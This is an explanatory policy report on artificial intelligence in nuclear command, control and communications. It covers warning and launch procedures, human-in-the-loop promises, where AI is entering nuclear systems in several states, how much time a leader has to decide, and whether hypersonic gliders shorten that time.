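# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control: the risks of escalation and the case for civil-society scrutiny

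## What is nuclear command and control, and how automated is it already?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to the forces that hold them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs some version of it. The American version consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Computers have done part of the work since the 1950s. Armed forces now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data. Supporters expect this to give leaders better information, while critics fear it will help start a nuclear war by mistake.

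The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, names five functions of NC3:

1. detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and judging what it is;
2. adaptive nuclear planning, or drawing up new strike options during a crisis;
3. decision-making conferencing, which connects the president with advisers;
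4. receiving and executing presidential orders;
5. enabling the management and direction of forces.

All five have to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that an enemy who thinks a clever first strike could disable the arsenal has a strong reason to strike early. So the United States spends heavily on communications that can survive an attack. But a single accidental or unauthorised explosion might also set off a war, so engineers design warheads that will not detonate unless their sensors register the spin and altitude changes of a real flight. Some weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right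 code.

Ensuring that valid launch orders are carried out can conflict with preventing mistaken or unauthorized launches. If a president lets junior commanders fire without further orders, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but a confused officer may start a nuclear war. Similarly, software that speeds up a valid order may also speed up a mistaken one. One common compromise is the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to agree on, or physically carry out, a step involving nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, found this rule throughout the chain of command in nuclear-armed states.

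### The path of a warning and an order

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what would happen if someone fired a ballistic missile at the United States. Infrared sensors on American satellites would detect the huge plume of heat from the missile's engines almost at once. The satellites would send the data to ground stations, which would pass it to NORAD (the joint US–Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack), to Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command would then tell their commanders how confident they were that an attack was under way.

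Ground-based radar provides a second check. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect the missile in mid-flight, track it and estimate where it will land. Under a practice called dual phenomenology, two independent sources that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning, because whatever causes a false alarm in one probably won't cause one in the other. For example, a patch of bright light may look like a rocket plume on an infrared satellite's sensor, but it won't produce the radar echo of a warhead heading for North America.

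The rule protects against faults in the sensors but much less against faults in the computers that combine and display their data. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in those computers. The rule also doesn't bind the president. Radar confirmation arrives minutes after the satellite warning, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before it comes.

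While the sensors gather data, officers assemble a conference call. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the process works from the bottom up. Advisers first compare the warning with other intelligence, then more senior people join, and last the president, if the matter is serious enough. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president immediately. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon's command centre convenes a more formal call, the nuclear decision conference.

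A military aide stays near the president at all times with a briefcase known as the "football", which contains communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one of these, ask Strategic Command to plan something else if time allows, or wait. To give an order, the president must prove his identity with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". The code only confirms his identity and does not unlock any weapon.

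The command centre then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check the authentication codes against sealed cards kept in their safes. On a submarine, a launch reportedly requires four people. Five two-person crews oversee each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch.

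Many people have a part in nuclear command and control, but the US president has had sole authority over nuclear use since a National Security Council policy of 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The two-person rule guards against a rogue officer or a forged message, but not against a president who has misunderstood the situation, so the quality of the information that reaches the president matters a great deal.

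### Three moments to fire, and five ways to decide

A state that believes it is under nuclear attack can respond at different points. Launch on warning means firing on sensor evidence alone, before any incoming warhead has exploded. A more cautious government could wait for the first detonations, which would show whether the attack was real, but it would lose whatever those warheads destroyed. It could also ride out the attack, retaliating only after it ends with the forces that survive, mainly submarines at sea.

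A false alarm could start a nuclear war if a government's policy is to launch on warning, whereas a government that waits to ride out an attack before responding would find half an hour later that nothing had landed.

The United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these options it would choose. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that the country keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it, because its forces can withstand a first strike. In *On the Precipice*, a study of AI and the modernisation of American NC3, Hays (2026) finds elements of all three options in US plans and considers the ambiguity an intentional part of deterrence. Sources also use the term "launch under attack" differently. Hays uses it for a response after the first detonations, whereas the Congressional Research Service associates it with a prompt launch before most of the warheads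 have landed. An official who plays down "launch under attack" may mean either.

Other states divide the decision differently, at least on paper:

- **France** is close to the American model. The president alone can order nuclear use.
- **Britain** gives the legal authority to the prime minister, but War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes parliamentary systems like the British one as leaning towards a collective decision. Each prime minister also writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home.
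- **Russia** gives the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff access to the codes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. Outsiders do not know whether a launch needs all three. War on the Rocks nonetheless counts Russia, with France, as nearest to the United States.
- **China** is the most opaque of the five. A Chinese military text from 2004 suggests that the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, a body of senior generals and party officials, or perhaps with its chair alone, who is also China's president.

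China's posture is also changing. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report of December 2025, describes an "early-warning counterstrike" posture in which satellites detect a missile launch within 90 seconds. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* compares this to launch on warning, because China could fire back before the first incoming warheads explode. If the Pentagon is right, another large arsenal is coming to depend on the speed and accuracy of its warning system.

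### Automation before AI

Machines have helped watch for nuclear attack for about seventy years. In the early 1950s the United States began work on SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence network against Soviet bombers. Its computers combined data from many radars into one picture of the sky and helped operators steer fighter aircraft towards intruders. The system was semi-automatic because people still made the decisions. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) followed, with giant radars in Alaska, Greenland and England covering the polar routes. Hays dates the work from 1957 to 1967. Infrared satellites supplemented the radars from 1970.

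Warning software today still does much the same job. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe programs that apply fixed rules to sensor data, identify a launch and its trajectory, and pass the result to human operators for validation. They count this as a form of AI. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear command for decades, and a government that promised to keep it out would have to switch off its early-warning software.

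Automation is very uneven across the system. Computers do most of the processing that turns raw signals into a warning, because no human could read the signals fast enough. The steps from the president's decision to the launch are far more manual and require several people to use cards, safes and keys. These steps are slow partly by design. Hays notes that the designers of permissive action links wanted friction in the process to leave room for a last human check. Feaver told the Senate that engineers could have built a fully automated launch system decades ago, but that every generation of American strategists thought the idea foolhardy. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system that came closer to full automation than anything in the United States.

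### Four kinds of software

The term "AI" covers programs that have little in common from a safety engineer's point of view. For nuclear command, it helps to distinguish them by their inputs, their outputs, and how thoroughly they can be tested before use.

| Kind | What it takes in | What it puts out | How far testing can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | Defined measurements, such as heat, position and speed | An alert or calculation that follows from written rules | Engineers can read the rules and check them case by case |
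| Machine learning | Data like the examples it trained on, such as images or radar returns | A label, a score or a forecast | Testers can measure error rates, which hold only for similar conditions |
| Language model | Text, and often images or sound | Text, such as a summary, an answer or a list of options | Testers can try only a sample of an endless range of questions |
| Agent | A goal, plus whatever it finds while pursuing it | A series of actions carried out with other software | Testers can run trials, but each action changes the situation for the next |

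Rule-based software can still be wrong, since its programmers may have left out a case, but an investigator can find the rule that failed. Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output.

In machine learning, a program derives its own patterns from examples. The most powerful variety, deep learning, passes data through many layers of simple calculations loosely modelled on the brain. A trained network can be deterministic and still be hard to verify, because what it has learned is stored in a vast number of numerical settings that no one can read as rules. Developers usually address this by testing the network on examples it was not trained on. For a nuclear attack there are no real examples, so the tests have to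 rely on missile trials and simulations.

A language model is a deep-learning system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise intelligence reports or propose courses of action, but these tasks often have no single right answer to check its output against. Many models choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An agent is usually built around a language model and can also search databases, run programs or give tasks to other agents. An error in an early step can carry through to later ones.

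Mishra and Reiner find that the AI now entering NC3 is narrow, meaning that each program performs one bounded task, but they expect military decision support to move towards systems of many cooperating agents. That would strain how the United States certifies nuclear equipment. Hays describes certification as a rigorous process for ensuring that a system performs exactly as intended, even in an extreme crisis. The present warning satellites have passed it, but he considers it an open question how anyone could give the same assurance once learning systems help merge the data or support the decision.

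### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop", one of three terms for how much control people have over an automated step. For example, a program in the warning process might judge whether a flash of heat is a missile launch. If a human is in the loop, the program cannot send its alert onward until an officer approves it. If a human is on the loop, the program sends the alert by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. If a human is out of the loop, the alert goes onward and no one has a chance to intervene.

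None of these terms describes how good the person's judgement is. An officer with four seconds to decide and a single button to press is formally in the loop. Many critics therefore ask for meaningful human control, a stricter standard under which the person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

The terms also apply to one step at a time. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means that the promise covers the warning of an attack as well as the launch order. But software already sorts the satellite data before any officer looks at it, and the Department of Defense does not specify which of those earlier steps count as critical. A president could keep complete control of the final order while everything he or she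 knows about the attack depends on judgements that a machine made first.

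## Where is AI entering nuclear systems, and why do militaries want it?

In the United States, AI that learns from data has so far entered the nuclear enterprise mostly in supporting roles. It helps maintain bombers, simulate warheads and, increasingly, guard networks against intruders. The software that combines warning data still follows written rules. For the work closest to a president's decision, such as drawing up strike options, public accounts describe intentions more than working systems. Outsiders know much less about the other nuclear-armed states.

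Most of the detail here comes from two surveys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports.

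Saalman's long inventory mixes systems that use AI with systems that might. She looks for those with the "strongest potential for AI integration" and warns that the exact role of AI is often unclear. Her list of AI applications on the B-52 bomber includes a hardened unit with a 5G network and a satellite link, although nothing in her description of the unit involves AI. She then reasons that the B-2 bomber probably has similar AI because it needs similar capabilities, which may be right but is a guess. In another paper, SIPRI describes the extent of military adoption of AI as a matter of debate.

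| Point of entry | What AI would do | Public evidence for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and warning | Merge data from many sensors and flag a possible attack | Rule-based software in use; machine learning probably under study |
| Intelligence analysis | Sort images, signals and reports to judge what an opponent is doing | In use for conventional war; proposed for nuclear command |
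| Planning of options | Compare forces, geography and threats, then draft strike plans | Proposed |
| Communications and network defence | Check that messages are genuine, keep links working, spot intruders | Network defence in development; the rest proposed |
| Maintenance | Inspect equipment and predict failures | Reported in use on B-52 bombers |

### From the sensors to the workshop

The Federation reports that the United States uses "classic AI", its term for rule-based programs, to combine data from several command centres for early warning. It thinks the military is probably exploring machine learning too, but could not tell whether anyone is considering generative AI, which produces text or images. Machine learning would be most useful where fixed rules are inadequate. A computer can use physics to calculate the path of an ordinary ballistic missile once its engines stop, but a hypersonic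 glide vehicle steers on its way to the target, so its path has to be guessed. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly built an AI to predict it.

The workshop's participants placed early warning among the low-stakes uses. That is reasonable for a program that merges data streams by fixed rules, but much harder to defend for one that has learned to judge whether a launch is an attack, because every later step starts from that judgement.

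When a warning arrives, advisers compare it with other intelligence. If satellites show bombers dispersing and submarines leaving port, a doubtful radar track looks more alarming. AI could combine such evidence far faster than a team of analysts, and the Pentagon already uses it this way in conventional war. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) cites its use in analysing intelligence and planning operations in Iran. Such a tool could reach nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried about this because nuclear and conventional forces share some systems, and officers may bring the output of a program they know from conventional operations into nuclear ones.

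The participants put planning, targeting and decision support (software that assesses a situation or proposes options while a person chooses) among the riskier uses of AI. Nuclear planners prepare menus of strike options from what they know about their own forces, the opponent's forces, geography and likely threats. The participants thought AI would need a great deal of data on all of these, drawn from established fact rather than theory. Planners can measure the range of their own missiles, but they have no comparable record of how an opponent behaves in a nuclear war.

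Generative AI is nonetheless entering related military work. In December 2024 the Department of Defense announced four pilot projects to spread generative tools across 15 kinds of task, including command and control and decision support. Saalman's account of the announcement doesn't mention nuclear forces. The Federation's report suggests that training, simulations and war games connected with nuclear command might be ready for language models, but adds that nobody understands the risks well.

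In communications, AI might confirm that a message comes from the right sender and eventually help forces keep operating when an enemy has cut their links, but both uses remain proposals. Network defence is further along, and is the one example Scharre and Depp give of continuing progress on AI in NC3. Software suits this job because a network produces far more log entries than people can read, and an intrusion may appear in them only as a slight change in traffic patterns.

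Maintenance is the least controversial use. Drones collect data on the outer surface of B-52s so crews can find damage more quickly and safely. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, published a strategy in 2024 for using AI to speed up simulations and compare them with inspection results. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident missile and notes that the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt.

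The workshop concluded that AI helps most where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and a person can check the result. A mechanic can inspect a part that a program flags as cracked, but nobody can check a program's estimate of a foreign leader's intentions that directly.

### What Strategic Command has said

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wrote in a March 2025 statement to a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton, 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and he repeated almost word for word the government's 2022 promise of a human in the loop. In a speech the previous October, which Saalman quotes, he had said that advanced systems could inform commanders faster but that the military must never let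 AI make the decisions.

The testimony also suggests that most of the adoption still lay ahead in early 2025. Cotton wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, and said the command needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification.

He did not specify which part of a decision AI should accelerate. Processing radar data faster is very different from choosing faster between strike options. Elsewhere in the same statement, he named more "decision space" for the president as an aim of modernisation, but faster systems may not give a leader more time.

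Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. When asked in June 2026 where integration stood, they said it was one of the Pentagon's many concerns and was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is broadly consistent with Cotton's testimony, since the command can want AI while the wider department focuses on other things.

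### The military case

One reason militaries want AI is that their equipment is ageing. Cotton told the Senate that the United States depends on ageing command systems with a "no-fail mission" and has to keep them running until their replacements arrive. The systems that need attention include airborne command posts, missile-warning satellites and the radio stations that broadcast to submarines. The weapons are old too. Minuteman III suffers from obsolete parts, and the Air Force plans to fly the B-52, a 65-year-old design, for at least another 25 years. AI software that predicts which component will fail next could prevent unexpected gaps in coverage.

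The Federation's report describes American modernisation as at an early stage, so designers still have time to decide where AI belongs. They can build in separate channels and manual checks if they decide now. Otherwise, someone will probably add AI later to a system that wasn't designed for it.

The second argument concerns the amount there is to watch. During the Cold War, American warning crews looked mainly for Soviet missiles and bombers. Cotton's testimony describes a more crowded picture:

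- China has more than 600 deliverable warheads and 320 new missile silos, and Strategic Command expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.
- Russia is working on a missile that could put a warhead into partial orbit, as well as a nuclear-powered cruise missile.
- North Korea is moving to solid-fuel missiles, which it can launch with much less warning.

Cotton also raised the possibility of several conflicts at once. Every new kind of weapon calls for new sensors, which add data that somebody has to interpret. Supporters of AI can fairly say that the alternative may be a tired crew with too many screens rather than a calm expert with plenty of time, and that such crews also make mistakes.

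Some scholars, including some in China, argue that better information might also make war less likely. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited by Saalman, argued that nuclear-armed states that distrust each other have trouble guessing each other's intentions, and that more efficient reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. If this is right, each side gains when the other's warning system improves. But the Tsinghua report also warned that the same reconnaissance could expose mobile missile launchers and increase the pressure to strike first.

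AI could also help protect the links that carry a president's order. Cotton listed cyberattack and a contested radio spectrum among five growing threats. A program that detects an intruder within seconds and helps operators reroute traffic would support the "always" half of the always/never dilemma without giving a machine any role in the decision to fire.

These are serious arguments, but they don't all support the same software. Old equipment is a reason to buy new equipment, but not necessarily equipment with AI. Workshop participants with government experience described the old equipment as an obstacle to AI, because much of the existing system is too outdated to run it. They also knew of no official US guidance or measures for comparing a proposed use of AI with alternatives, such as a change of doctrine that would give a president just as much extra time. The case for AI is strong in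 maintenance and network defence, where engineers can measure whether the software works. The benefits could be larger in decision support, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

### What other nuclear-armed states are doing

**China** has published little about its nuclear command system. A November 2025 government white paper lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. Saalman infers that AI would help China's missile force sift data and pass on warnings more quickly. The direct evidence is about AI in military technology more generally. A state-owned missile and aerospace company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. In 2020 the armed forces reportedly ordered an AI platform to detect cyber threats. Chinese satellites with AI on board have picked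 out small objects and tracked an American aircraft carrier.

Any of this could serve nuclear forces, but it doesn't establish that China already uses AI in the steps between a warning and a launch order. Saalman also suggests that AI may assist the crews of nuclear-capable bombers, including the H-20, which is still in development. She finds that Chinese discussions of AI don't cover the country's submarine-launched missiles.

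**India** says even less. A long official report on military AI from 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman found that Indian diplomats refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear systems. The information that has emerged concerns factories and aircraft. In February 2025, the director of a government missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production, including that of the nuclear-capable Agni missiles. India's Rafale fighters, which Saalman counts among its nuclear forces, can carry a French image processor that works up to 100 times faster than earlier models. She infers that some of India's older Mirage aircraft may have received AI too, because France has upgraded its own.

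France appears in the record mainly as a supplier and user of AI for combat aircraft. Its own Rafales also carry nuclear missiles, so AI has probably reached aircraft with a nuclear role. But that doesn't show how a French president would receive a warning or send an order.

**Russia** is developing Poseidon, which Cotton describes as an autonomous underwater vehicle that may carry a two-megaton warhead. Because Poseidon is a delivery system, its autonomy would matter after a decision to launch, and we can't tell from the word "autonomous" what kind of software steers it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to nuclear command as well as to conventional forces. That is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's account of the United States, and Poseidon alone is not enough evidence that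 Russia is racing to do so.

The case that **Britain** and **Pakistan** are adding AI to their nuclear systems rests only on a general inference. The Federation's report observes that all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, which gives each of them an opportunity to add AI but does not show that either country is doing so. Saalman's survey covers neither country, so it is not evidence that they have held back.

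The secrecy is itself dangerous. Participants in the Federation's workshop warned that a government that cannot see what its rival has installed may assume the worst, for instance that the rival has connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles. It might then act on that assumption.

### Do militaries want AI mainly for conventional war?

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the worry about nuclear AI is largely misplaced. Armed forces buy AI to save money, time and staff, or to do things they currently do badly. In conventional war they have to find moving targets, strike them, check the result and repeat this thousands of times. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance, and nobody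 expects to fire them in rapid cycles for weeks.

The argument works well for targeting but less well for warning, where the difficulty is deciding within minutes whether a faint and confusing signal is an attack. The commentary gives this kind of problem, too much data and too little time, as the reason militaries buy AI.

The commentary's most striking evidence comes from a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The commentary states that none of the projects used AI for nuclear decisions. The study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected requests that the PLA had published in 2023 and 2024, picked out the AI-related ones with keyword searches and a language model, and then read a large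 subset themselves.

Nuclear command was unlikely to appear in this sample because the documents were all unclassified. The PLA posted them to attract companies, especially ones that had not worked for it before, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons systems, which does not mean that China isn't building any. They chose not to count the requests by military task, so the commentary's figure of zero does not come from such a count.

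The absence is still some evidence, because the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive matters. It publicly requested software to track satellites, detect submarines and produce deepfakes. If it had wanted nuclear decision aids from commercial suppliers, it might have revealed that too.

But "nuclear decisions" is a narrow category. The same requests include systems that would collect news, social media and business data, forecast political tensions and support decisions at the strategic level. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA values decision support partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps. If a crisis with the United States turned nuclear, senior commanders who had come to rely on such forecasts would probably keep reading them, even though nobody had bought the software for nuclear use.

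## How long does a leader have to decide, and would AI shorten that time?

A leader's decision window is an incoming missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect the missile, assess the threat, brief the leader and carry out an order. An American president who wanted to fire land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroyed them would probably have less than ten minutes. AI might add a minute or two by speeding up the assessment, if nothing else changed. A policy of waiting out the attack could add hours or days.

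### Counting the minutes

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimated minute by minute how such an attack would unfold. A satellite detects the Russian missiles one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real. Officers then notify the president and get advisers on the line, and at about minute 9 the head of Strategic Command spends about a minute explaining the threat and the options. The president can deliberate from minute 10 to minute 17. Getting the order to the launch crews, including identity and code checks, takes the next five minutes. The missiles need another five minutes to leave their silos. The first Russian warheads explode between minute 27 and minute 30.

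| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile from about 2,800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 to 30 | 15 |
| Detection, assessment and briefing | −10 | −10 |
| Sending and authenticating the order | −5 | −5 |
| Getting all the missiles out of their silos | −5 | −5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7 to 10** | **−5** |

Public figures for submarine-launched missiles are scarce. Hays puts the warning at "only minutes". The 15 minutes in the table is a manufacturer's design figure for a proposed non-nuclear missile, from the Lexington Institute's *Non-Nuclear Missile Answers New Targeting Needs*. It is therefore a rough guide, and a missile launched from nearer the coast would take less time. With 15 minutes, if the president gave the order the moment the briefing ended, the first warheads would land just as the crews were sending their launch signals.

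Silos would be hard to destroy in such an attack, however. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, studied submarine missiles flown on a flatter path that shortens the flight. They calculated that missiles of the time could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away, and possibly 3,000 km, but would need manoeuvring warheads to destroy hardened targets. The CIA (1982) had expected Soviet submarines to fire on standard trajectories even if they moved closer to the United States. Both judgements are old, and missiles have improved since.

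Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. They worried that a nearby submarine might be more dangerous to the president than to the missile silos. Congress ordered their study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre working for the Pentagon.

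Other estimates for the intercontinental case vary widely. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the president less than 10 minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote at most 12 minutes and allow only two to launch a land-based missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives the president two or three minutes at best.

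The time available to decide depends largely on how sure the president wants to be. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waited until minute 15 for that second check would have two minutes left, close to NTI's figure.

### Who would keep two minutes saved by AI?

If AI took two minutes off the assessment and nothing else changed, a president with seven minutes to decide would have nine. In the submarine case, the shortfall would shrink from five minutes to three, and the president would still have no time to decide.

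A saving of two minutes is a generous assumption, because software that interprets sensor data can mainly speed up the three minutes between the first detection and the warning teams' report. Most of the next five minutes is spent reaching people, and Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. Software also can't help a radar detect a missile before it rises above the radar's horizon.

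Still, Hays reasonably argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for a longer conference with more people. Chambers and colleagues don't discuss AI in these terms, but their account of how a president decides supports the point. They describe officials going back and forth between working out what is happening and deciding how to respond. Getting a reliable answer early would give the president time to ask further questions.

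They also found that, when time is shortest, a president would probably get the facts by voice or video link, without the kind of visual models that help officials follow a hurricane. The Pentagon approved requirements for a better decision-support tool in early 2018.

AI might gain leaders more time before a launch than after one. During the Cold War, watch officers across the US government tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, but Chambers and colleagues found that this practice had declined. Software that detected unusual preparations might give a government hours or days of extra notice, but evidence of an opponent's intentions is far more ambiguous than a rocket's plume.

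Critics doubt that the leader would get to keep the time, and they have four main reasons.

Officials may tighten procedures to match the faster software, for instance by expecting the order at minute 15 instead of minute 17. There is some historical evidence for this. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), the United States set its present timeline during the Cold War so that it could launch land-based missiles before incoming ones landed. A declassified 1968 Air Force history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Planners evidently saw warning time as time in which to launch. But procedures can also loosen. Chambers and colleagues report that by 2019 the Pentagon had made its conference scripts more conversational and had focused its training less on a massive attack.

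The opponent might speed up too, though this is mostly conjecture. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that states which feel at a disadvantage may accept riskier AI in return for faster decisions, but they call discussion of AI's effects on nuclear risk "largely speculative". China is building a faster warning system, but it also has hundreds of new silos and might want such a system whatever software the Americans used. Faster software wouldn't shorten a missile's flight time, but each government, knowing the other could fire sooner, might feel it had to decide earlier in a crisis.

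Events elsewhere in a war may also move faster. In the opening weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit a target about every four minutes. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, a contest that one military analysis cited by AI Frontiers called a "90-second war". AI has therefore accompanied very fast conventional fighting, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the war does not show how such a pace would affect a nuclear decision. Chambers and colleagues offer a plausible link: a worsening military situation could create pressure to use nuclear weapons within hours or days, and the fighting might already have damaged the warning sensors. Faster changes at the front would also make a president's briefing go out of date sooner.

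Finally, people may expect leaders to act sooner. If a screen shows a confident answer at minute 2, a president who is still asking questions at minute 12 may look indecisive. This is also conjecture, though not a far-fetched one. Chambers and colleagues advised against structuring the conference in a way that pushes the president to decide, which suggests they thought this could happen. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days. That is a reason to fear haste in general, but it isn't evidence about AI.

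The risk from tighter procedures is therefore the best supported of the four. It is also the easiest for a government to prevent, because the government writes the procedures.

### Do hypersonic weapons cut the window to single digits?

AI may also affect how long a leader has to decide through the weapons it helps to steer. In a boost-glide weapon, a rocket accelerates a glider to hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound, and the glider then flies unpowered through the upper atmosphere. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that these weapons, which use AI-enabled controls, can manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. It concludes that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

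Part of that drop comes from comparing two different quantities. Hays gives 15–30 minutes as the whole warning time for an intercontinental attack, which also has to cover assessment, briefing and launch. On Blair's timeline, the president could already have only seven minutes to decide in an attack with ordinary ballistic missiles.

Gliders don't arrive much sooner, either. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic missile launched on the same type of rocket, using flight-test data from an American prototype, the HTV-2. The glider arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic missile on its usual high path, but later than one on a flatter, depressed trajectory. The glider takes a shorter route than a warhead that arcs more than 1,000 km above the Earth, but air resistance slows it. A glider that starts at 6 km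 per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

The flight time would be well above single digits. In the simulation, the glide begins about 10 minutes after launch, when the weapon has covered 3,100 km. If the target is 8,100 km from the launch site, the glider has 5,000 km left. Even if it kept its initial glide speed of 6.1 km per second, it would need nearly 14 more minutes, for a total of about 24.

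| | Ballistic missile, usual path | Ballistic missile, depressed path | Boost-glide weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time over intercontinental distance | Longest | Shortest | In between |
| Height for most of the flight | Far above the atmosphere | Lower, but mostly above the atmosphere | About 50 km, then lower |
| What satellites can see | The launch | The launch | The launch and most of the glide |
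| When ground radar can see it | In mid-flight | Later, because it flies lower | In the last few hundred kilometres |

Satellites can detect a glider because friction with the air makes it extremely hot. Tracy and Wright compared its calculated infrared glow with the sensitivity of American warning satellites. If a glider started at 6 km per second, the older satellites could detect it for the first 19 minutes of its glide, which would cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. A newer system, whose sensitivity they had to estimate, could follow it almost to the end. By the time the glider grew too dim for the newer system to detect, it would be too slow to turn more than about 200 km to either side.

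Gliders mainly reduce the warning time from ground radar. Because they fly low, the curve of the Earth hides them until they are a few hundred kilometres away, which at 3 km per second leaves about two minutes. Satellites would detect an attack as early as before, but the radar confirmation that dual phenomenology requires might come after the president had to decide. A country that relied on radar alone would lose most of its warning time.

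Chambers and colleagues were less confident about the satellites. They warned in 2019 that the American system might not give timely warning of fast manoeuvring weapons, and thought that the ability to detect and track them was many years away. The two views can be reconciled, because Tracy and Wright calculated whether a glider is bright enough for a sensor to pick up, but a warning system also has to follow it and predict where it is going. Hays also points to a gap in radar coverage. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south.

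The simulation is also limited because it is based on a prototype that flew in 2010 and 2011. Wright and Tracy (2023) report in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* that Russia has since deployed a nuclear-armed glider, Avangard, whose capabilities are not publicly known. A better glider might hold its speed for longer, but it would still have to cross the same distance.

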